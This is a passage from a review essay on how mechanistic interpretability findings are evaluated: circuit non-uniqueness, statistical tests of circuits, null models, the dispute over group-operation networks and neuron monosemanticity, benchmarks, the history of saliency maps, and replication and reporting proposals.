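The paper calls the apparent difference "phantom specialization". To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules: copy from the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. On the copying task, the tests could have missed an accuracy advantage smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They also could not detect specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

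The shared core is the strongest evidence that the circuits have a common mechanism. Good performance on another band's prompts would not be enough, because two different algorithms can both give correct answers. But if the core accounts for nearly all of the circuits' performance, the other edges hardly matter. This makes the language-model result milder than the XOR result, where the explanations could contradict each other. These circuits look more like one mechanism with a varying set of extra edges.

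Scoring circuits by their overlap with a reference can penalize one that works equally well. Suppose a reference circuit has 100 edges, 60 of them in the core, and a second run finds the same core with 40 different extras. The second circuit recovers 60% of the reference. Its Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits, is 60/140, or 0.43. Both scores suggest a partial failure, although the second circuit may do the task equally well. Even repeated runs on the same frequency band gave different circuits, so a method could score poorly against a circuit it had found in an earlier run. Ablating whole components instead of edges would only hide the differences, because it keeps edges that ACDC rejected. The paper instead recommends running a method several times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

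### Circuits that recur on every task

A circuit may also be stable but give little information about its task. Li and Subramani found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts on each of six tasks, in five models. Each prompt's circuit contained the 10% of components with the highest scores, and the task's circuit contained the components that appeared in at least half of those prompt circuits.

EAP-IG circuits were highly consistent within a task, with the task's circuit covering a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. One reason the gaps were not larger is that MLP layers dominated many circuits, making up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma 2 models.

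Circuits of single neurons had the opposite problem. Ablating them damaged their own task far more than other tasks, but with EAP-IG the task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the circuit for a typical prompt. With these methods, neither level gave a circuit that was both general and specific.

Overlap was again a poor guide to mechanism, because the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Whole-component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

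### Strict tests of published circuits

If many circuits can score well, a researcher needs to know whether a particular one meets a fixed standard. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements into statistical tests:

- **Preserving behaviour.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The researchers allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
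- **Localisation.** With the circuit ablated, the remaining model's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score. Any relationship means that the rest of the model still carries information about the task.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits:

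| Circuit | Preserves behaviour | Localised | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" (compiled with Tracr) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled with Tracr) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Python documentation | No | No | Yes |
| IOI | No | No | No |
| Greater-than | No | No | No |

The two compiled circuits passed every test, which gives some confidence in the tests. The induction and documentation circuits come from very small transformers, while the two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

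The first test would fail a circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 too low on every prompt, but pass one that was 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the data revealed no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss one. None of the tests checks for rival circuits, so a circuit that passes all three might not be the only one.

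### Beating 100 random circuits

Shi and colleagues also offer an easier test, which compares a circuit with random ones. An invented example shows how little this can prove.

Suppose a model has 1,000 edges. A task depends on ten of them, and each of the ten adds 0.1 to a circuit's faithfulness. A researcher proposes a circuit of 50 edges that contains only four of the ten, so it scores 0.4. The researcher compares it with 100 random circuits of 50 edges. Random circuits of this size average 0.5 essential edges and a score of 0.05. Only about one in 1,000 contains four or more essential edges, so the proposed circuit will probably score higher than all 100.

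*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula for the *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of random circuits that score at least as high) / (100 + 1).

Here *p* is 1/101, or 0.0099, which most researchers would call significant. A circuit with all ten essential edges would get the same value. The test shows that the proposed circuit is better than chance, but it can't distinguish a circuit that is missing most of the mechanism from one that has all of it.

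The comparison also favors the proposed circuit because a search method chose it from a huge number of possibilities, often using the same kind of score as the comparison, whereas the random circuits were chosen without a search.

Real circuits show the same weakness. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, yet both failed all three strict tests. Shi and colleagues built the random circuits from complete paths between input and output so that they could carry a signal, but even a very large random circuit can lack an edge that the task needs.

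Li and Subramani's results suggest using another task's circuit as a harder control than a random set of components. On most tasks, ablating the task's whole-component circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers. These circuits failed the same test when the control was another task's circuit.

Random controls can still provide evidence that a set of components matters for a task. Li and colleagues chose eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using artificial strings of symbols, then ablated them on a task about written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random sets of heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter for the report task, though another set of eight might matter just as much.

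### Null models and uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance findings. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. It recommends that they state which alternatives they considered, test the result against a null model that lacks the proposed mechanism, and report how much the explanation varies with the data, random seeds and interventions.

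A null model might have random weights throughout, like the controls for alignment maps and SAEs, or only in the layers under study. Comparing against a null model is fairer than comparing against randomly drawn circuits, because the method searches for a circuit in both the original model and the null model.

In the paper's demonstration, linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing in every layer of BERT, an early language model. But they were not statistically distinguishable in any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat those trained on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since the vectors for individual words already carry much of it.

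This control removes some false discoveries, but it can't distinguish between A and B in the two-component model. Both would beat a random network, and more data would only confirm that they score equally well. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, instead of whichever one their method returns.

### One right answer or a class of answers

Non-uniqueness undermines any score that counts how much of a published circuit a method recovers from an ordinary model, because a different circuit may be just as good. Models with known mechanisms partly avoid this problem. InterpBench's strict training discourages rival circuits, so overlap with the known circuit is a more reasonable score there, but the test then leaves out a difficulty that methods will face in ordinary models.

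MIB's CPR and CMD allow for more than one right answer, since any faithful circuit can score well, but we can't tell from a tie whether two circuits describe the same mechanism. Organisers could address this by asking entrants to predict the effects of interventions that nobody used to find the circuits. Explanations that led to the same predictions would count as equivalent and get the same score. In the two-component model, "only A" and "only B" would tie on normal runs, but each would lead to a wrong prediction when the other component was set to 1.

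Some researchers would accept several equally good circuits because they take a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only needs to support prediction and control. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same results. Realists, who think the network runs one particular algorithm, would want to identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they also need evidence that singles out their algorithm, so they have just as much reason to want tests that separate the candidates.

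Classes of equivalent explanations are hard to score because two circuits are equivalent only relative to a list of interventions, which researchers have to choose. Zero ablation and resampling can rank the same pair of circuits differently, and a sufficiently flexible alignment map can predict the results of swaps without describing the model. A class may also be too large to report in full. Nobody can use a list of 45,543 explanations, although a summary of what they have in common might be useful.

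The evidence from language models favours scoring classes of circuits over abandoning benchmarks. In the Pythia models, the circuits shared a common core that accounted for almost all of their performance, and a benchmark could test whether methods find that core. This evidence comes from one copying task and a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. If larger models have faithful circuits with little in common, as the XOR network may, organisers could score only the predictions.

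## Whether shared standards would make findings accumulate

Findings accumulate when later researchers can reuse an earlier result, correct it or refute it. Comparable scores help but don't guarantee this, since translation researchers had a common score for years and mostly ignored the better ones that followed. MIB has already had some effect. Arora and colleagues chose an attribution method partly because it did well there, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried the benchmark's best circuit method and rejected it. Both choices were about methods, but two recent disputes show what it takes to build on or overturn a claim about how a network works.

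### Two explanations of the same small networks

One dispute was about networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, which is roughly a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. For example, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same result as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles, *a* and *b*, and has to name the single shuffle *ab* with the same result.

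Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks use representations, which are matrices that multiply in the same way as the shuffles combine. If ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, then ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). The network would give each possible answer *c* the score

tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*)⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the highest trace that any of these products can have.

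Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and described a different algorithm. Their networks seemed to sort shuffles into cosets, such as the 24 shuffles that move the first card to third place. If *a* is one of those and *b* moves the card in third place to fifth, then *ab* (*a* followed by *b*) must move the first card to fifth place. A few facts like this are enough to identify *ab*.

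Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) then found structure that neither paper had described, and used it to bring the two accounts together in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two earlier explanations as partly correct but impossible to compare, because the experiments used different methods.

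A benchmark like MIB's circuit track would not have settled this. Nobody disputed which part of these small networks computed the answer, so both sides could have proposed the same circuit and received the same score. Checking the algorithms' outputs wouldn't have helped either, because both algorithms give the correct answer for every pair of shuffles. The weights are also ambiguous, because a pattern that depends only on cosets can also be written as a sum of entries from representation matrices, so finding such entries is evidence for both accounts.

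A common set of trained networks and a fixed list of interventions would have been more useful. Each side could have predicted the results in advance, and its failed predictions would have shown what its explanation left out. But ranking the two explanations would still have put an incomplete one first, and someone had to think of a better one.

Wilson Wu and colleagues did use a score to show that their explanation was better than earlier ones. They turned it into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Testing the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would also establish its accuracy, but a good explanation should make much of that work unnecessary. Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for nearly half of the networks they trained, while they could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. An explanation gets a better score of this kind if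 it accounts for more of the network, which isn't true of a circuit score. However, this method would be very hard to apply to a language model.

Lan and colleagues argue that the dispute shows the field needs formal auditing, because a hospital or bank couldn't have known which paper to trust. But findings accumulated in this case without formal auditing, as later researchers reused the task, noticed the conflict and resolved it within about two years. They had unusual advantages, because the networks were tiny and anyone could train more of them.

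### Counting neurons with one job

The other dispute is about individual neurons in language models. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so they trained SAEs to separate them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mostly mistaken. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the view he now rejects. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be strongly positive or strongly negative has two.

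Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Earlier figures were far lower. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of the same model's neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure. They had GPT-4 describe each neuron, then checked how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. In the same year, Anthropic researchers had a person rate the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0.

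| Model | What researchers counted or rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons with a description that predicted their activations well enough | 1.7% |
| One-layer model, 2023 | How interpretable the median neuron was, from 0 to 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | About 70% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures come closest to a fair comparison, but they measure different things, because a poor description can miss a neuron's only meaning and a good one can perfectly predict a neuron with two. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both better tools and a different definition of success, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the Qwen figure. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only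 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

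Cammarata acknowledges most of the difficulty. He explains in a footnote that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

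To test whether the definition is too loose, researchers could mix passages that activate two unrelated neurons and ask the same judges whether the mixture has one main job. If the judges often find one, the 90% is weak evidence about the network. On Cammarata's account, a real offshoot should also appear during training after the meaning it grew from, and the mixture can't reproduce that history.

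### What other researchers could reuse

Goodfire published a companion paper on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and didn't repeat the 90% estimate. They report that the majority of neurons have either one kind of function or one that is overwhelmingly more important than the rest, and they accept that some neurons really do have several meanings. Their other results are more precise:

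- Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- A judge that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.

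Random text is an easy comparison because a description that mentions Colorado rules out nearly all of it. The 2.9% figure is the most useful to other researchers because it comes with a procedure they can repeat.

Eighteen days later, the pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) kept the 2.9% limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with model size in three other families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

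The post also corrects the original figure of 7.8%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few of its many "expert" blocks of neurons and to one shared block that handles every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the expert neurons but left the shared block untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared block too, the same rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, though 12% was enough when the neurons to keep were chosen from a single pool that included the shared block.

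Despite its title, the post does not refute the 90% claim, because it measures how many neurons matter on a token, and a network could need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear job. The result does weaken the hope that a person could read the whole calculation. The post is recent and had drawn no comments, so other researchers may still find errors in it. Still, inneratom-ai reused one of Goodfire's results, extended it to new models and corrected it without a leaderboard. The 90% figure came with no fixed rule that other researchers could apply, although inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it.

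Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic's fellowship programme, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. These results are a good reason to include neurons as a baseline, whether or not 90% of them have a single function.

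### The case for common standards

Both disputes would have been easier to follow if the researchers had measured the same thing. Sharkey and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that unless researchers test hypotheses thoroughly, their studies leave too much room for subjective interpretation and provide no objective way to choose between competing explanations. Mueller and colleagues wanted MIB to provide lasting standards for comparing methods.

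Barez and colleagues propose a broader standard, which would apply to SAEs, circuits, probes and steering vectors. They want researchers to report all five of these dimensions, including the unfavourable results:

| Dimension | Question | One possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | The correlation between the two |
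| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | The share of prompts on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between random seeds, or between paraphrases of a prompt |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | How much performance survives when only these components are active |
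| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | The improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

Reporting all five would prevent some common mistakes. A researcher couldn't present a convincing description as evidence of a causal role, for example, or publish the best of several seeds without showing the others.

The framework's formulas aren't yet specific enough to make results comparable. It defines sufficiency as the circuit's score divided by the full model's, with everything outside the circuit set to "some reference values". It doesn't specify those values, although the choice can reverse a ranking. The formula also omits the baseline that MIB subtracts, so its scores can't be compared with MIB's. The framework also uses "completeness" differently from Wang and colleagues, who tested whether a circuit and its model respond alike when more components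 are ablated.

Specificity also depends on the number of control behaviours, because it is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and all the controls. Suppose ablating a circuit has an effect of 3 on its own task and 0.5 on each control. With two controls, the score is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. With ten, it is 3 / (3 + 5) = 0.375, although the circuit is the same. Researchers would have to use the same controls before they could compare their scores.

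Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point and acknowledge that its thresholds may be arbitrary, that a full evaluation may take too many resources for large studies, and that human studies are slow and subjective. The framework works well as a list of questions, but to make it a standard like SacreBLEU, somebody would have to specify exact interventions, controls and formulas for particular tasks.

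### Objections to leaderboards

Leaderboards work in most of machine learning because scores are based on known answers. An image classifier built on a bad idea will usually do badly on new images, so researchers can work fast, use weak statistics and still discard most of their mistakes. Interpretability has no equivalent score for how well researchers understand a network's internals. If they copy these habits, they will use weak statistics without a test that catches most of the resulting mistakes. On this view, each researcher has to ask how a result might be misleading and design a test that would show whether it is.

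Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip that ran three old video games. They disabled one transistor at a time and found some that only one game needed. Each of these transistors does a basic job that happened to matter for that game, so calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would have been an easy mistake. The analysis looked reasonable, and only people who already knew how the chip worked could see what it had missed.

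One reply is that the chip example is itself a reason to test methods on systems that people already understand. InterpBench does this for neural networks, but a gain of a few points on such artificial models can't replace careful controls. The objection is therefore much stronger against trusting a leaderboard alone than against having one, because a failure on a known mechanism still needs explaining.

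A flawed score also does more harm once people compete on it. A team could lead MIB's variable track with a map that computes the variable instead of finding it in the model, and a company could report cleaner neurons by using a looser definition of what counts as one job. Organisers can add controls, hide the test data and revise the formula, but the history of BLEU suggests researchers may be slow to adopt the revised score.

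Another risk is that the field will agree too early on which units explanations should use. If researchers had decided in 2024 that explanations must consist of SAE features, benchmarks would not have accepted a study of neurons. A benchmark can also protect against this if it accepts different units. MIB does, and its poor results for SAE features gave researchers an early reason to question the most popular unit. Those results don't directly support Cammarata's claim, because the "neurons" in MIB's comparison weren't the MLP neurons he studied.

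### What happened with saliency maps

Interpretability researchers have tried to standardise evaluation before, for saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that most influenced a model's answer. By 2018 many methods could produce these maps, and people mostly judged the methods by whether the maps looked right.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. They also compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on random labels. Simple gradient maps were sensitive to these changes, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gave sharp, attractive pictures, hardly changed. The method behaved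 much like an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a trained model.

These checks can reject a method but can't rank the ones that pass. Removal tests were meant to rank them, on the reasoning that deleting the pixels a map marks as important should make the model fail if the map is right. But the model might fail instead because its training images had no large grey patches. Zero ablation causes the same difficulty in circuits. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) therefore deleted the pixels from the whole dataset and trained a new model on what remained. Several widely used methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

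That solution had its own faults, one being that the retrained model is not the one the map was supposed to explain. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong et al., 2022) also showed that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the image's class. If a map outlines a bird precisely, deleting that region leaves a bird-shaped hole that the retrained model can learn to recognise.

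Tomsett and colleagues (2020) tested several saliency metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* and found them statistically unreliable and inconsistent with each other, so a ranking of methods could depend on the metric. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the failures in the original sanity checks came from the tasks used, not from the methods. Researchers responded by developing more metrics, and toolkits now collect dozens of them, but no single score became the standard.

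Saliency research is a closer precedent for mechanistic interpretability than translation, since nobody had the correct saliency map for an ordinary model either. Its history is discouraging for anyone who hopes that more work on metrics will produce a good ranking. But the random-weights check remained in use despite the criticism, and other researchers adapted it to SAEs, probes and alignment maps. The check tests whether a method would give the same result for a network that had learned nothing. This kind of test is easy to apply to new methods because it doesn't require agreement about what a good explanation looks like.

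### Public review, replication and reporting rules

Lan and colleagues propose organising criticism instead of ranking methods. Much of what experts know about a paper's weaknesses is scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't find it and it may disappear. They want a public platform where anyone can attach a replication, a failed extension or an objection to a published claim at any time. Patterns in these discussions would become guidelines that the community could keep revising. They also want to record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone then showed that a form of ablation was misleading, readers could find every circuit claim that relied on it.

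This would probably have been more useful than a leaderboard for the group-operations dispute. Someone could have recorded the conflict and listed the differences in method as soon as the second paper appeared. But the platform doesn't exist yet, and it needs experts to do unpaid work that earns less credit than a new paper. Support for it is also less independent than it looks. Barez and colleagues cite the proposal, but Barez, Lan and Oozeer co-wrote both papers, and most of the people behind the proposal are affiliated with one company, Martian. Barez and colleagues describe the proposal as largely conceptual.

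Reporting guidelines would take less work than shared benchmarks or metrics. For a claim like Cammarata's, a minimal report would give the number of neurons and how the researchers chose them, whether they counted neurons or poles, which activations they included, the rule for what counts as one job, who applied it, and the result for random directions. Researchers could report all this without agreeing on which definition is best.

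Lan and colleagues' model is MIAME, a list of the minimum information that biologists should report about experiments on gene activity. Its record suggests that somebody also has to check that authors follow the list. In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, Ioannidis and colleagues (2009) tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 papers published several years after MIAME appeared. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and failed with ten, mainly because the data were missing or the authors hadn't described the analysis fully. No journal or funder in interpretability consistently checks that authors follow reporting guidelines.

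Replication tests a claim more directly. Second Look Research plans to publish open replications of interpretability and safety studies in one place. Replication can also apply a new method to an old result, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does with a technique that traces how features in a language model affect each other. This is useful because the results can be compared with a mechanism that other researchers have already worked out by different means. Most interpretability experiments need only open models and modest computing power, so replication should be easier here than in biology. But a misleading result can also replicate perfectly. For example, anyone who repeats a zero ablation with the same settings will get the same number, however badly the zeros disrupt the model.

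A May 2026 proposal is therefore that claims should be falsifiable and predictive as well as reproducible. The neuron dispute shows why all three matter. The claim that a neuron has one main job is hard to falsify as long as any chain of related meanings can count as one job. A prediction that the neuron will activate on 50 specified new passages, but not on 50 specified similar ones, is easy to falsify, and other researchers can check it without agreeing on what a job is.

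A benchmark that scored predictions about new interventions would also work for both disputes. Entrants could use neurons, SAE features, matrices or cosets, and an incomplete explanation would earn credit for the cases it got right. But an entrant might predict well by fitting another model to past results, without explaining anything. Limiting the length of the explanation would make that harder. Wilson Wu and colleagues set a similar requirement, that their proof take less work than checking every case.
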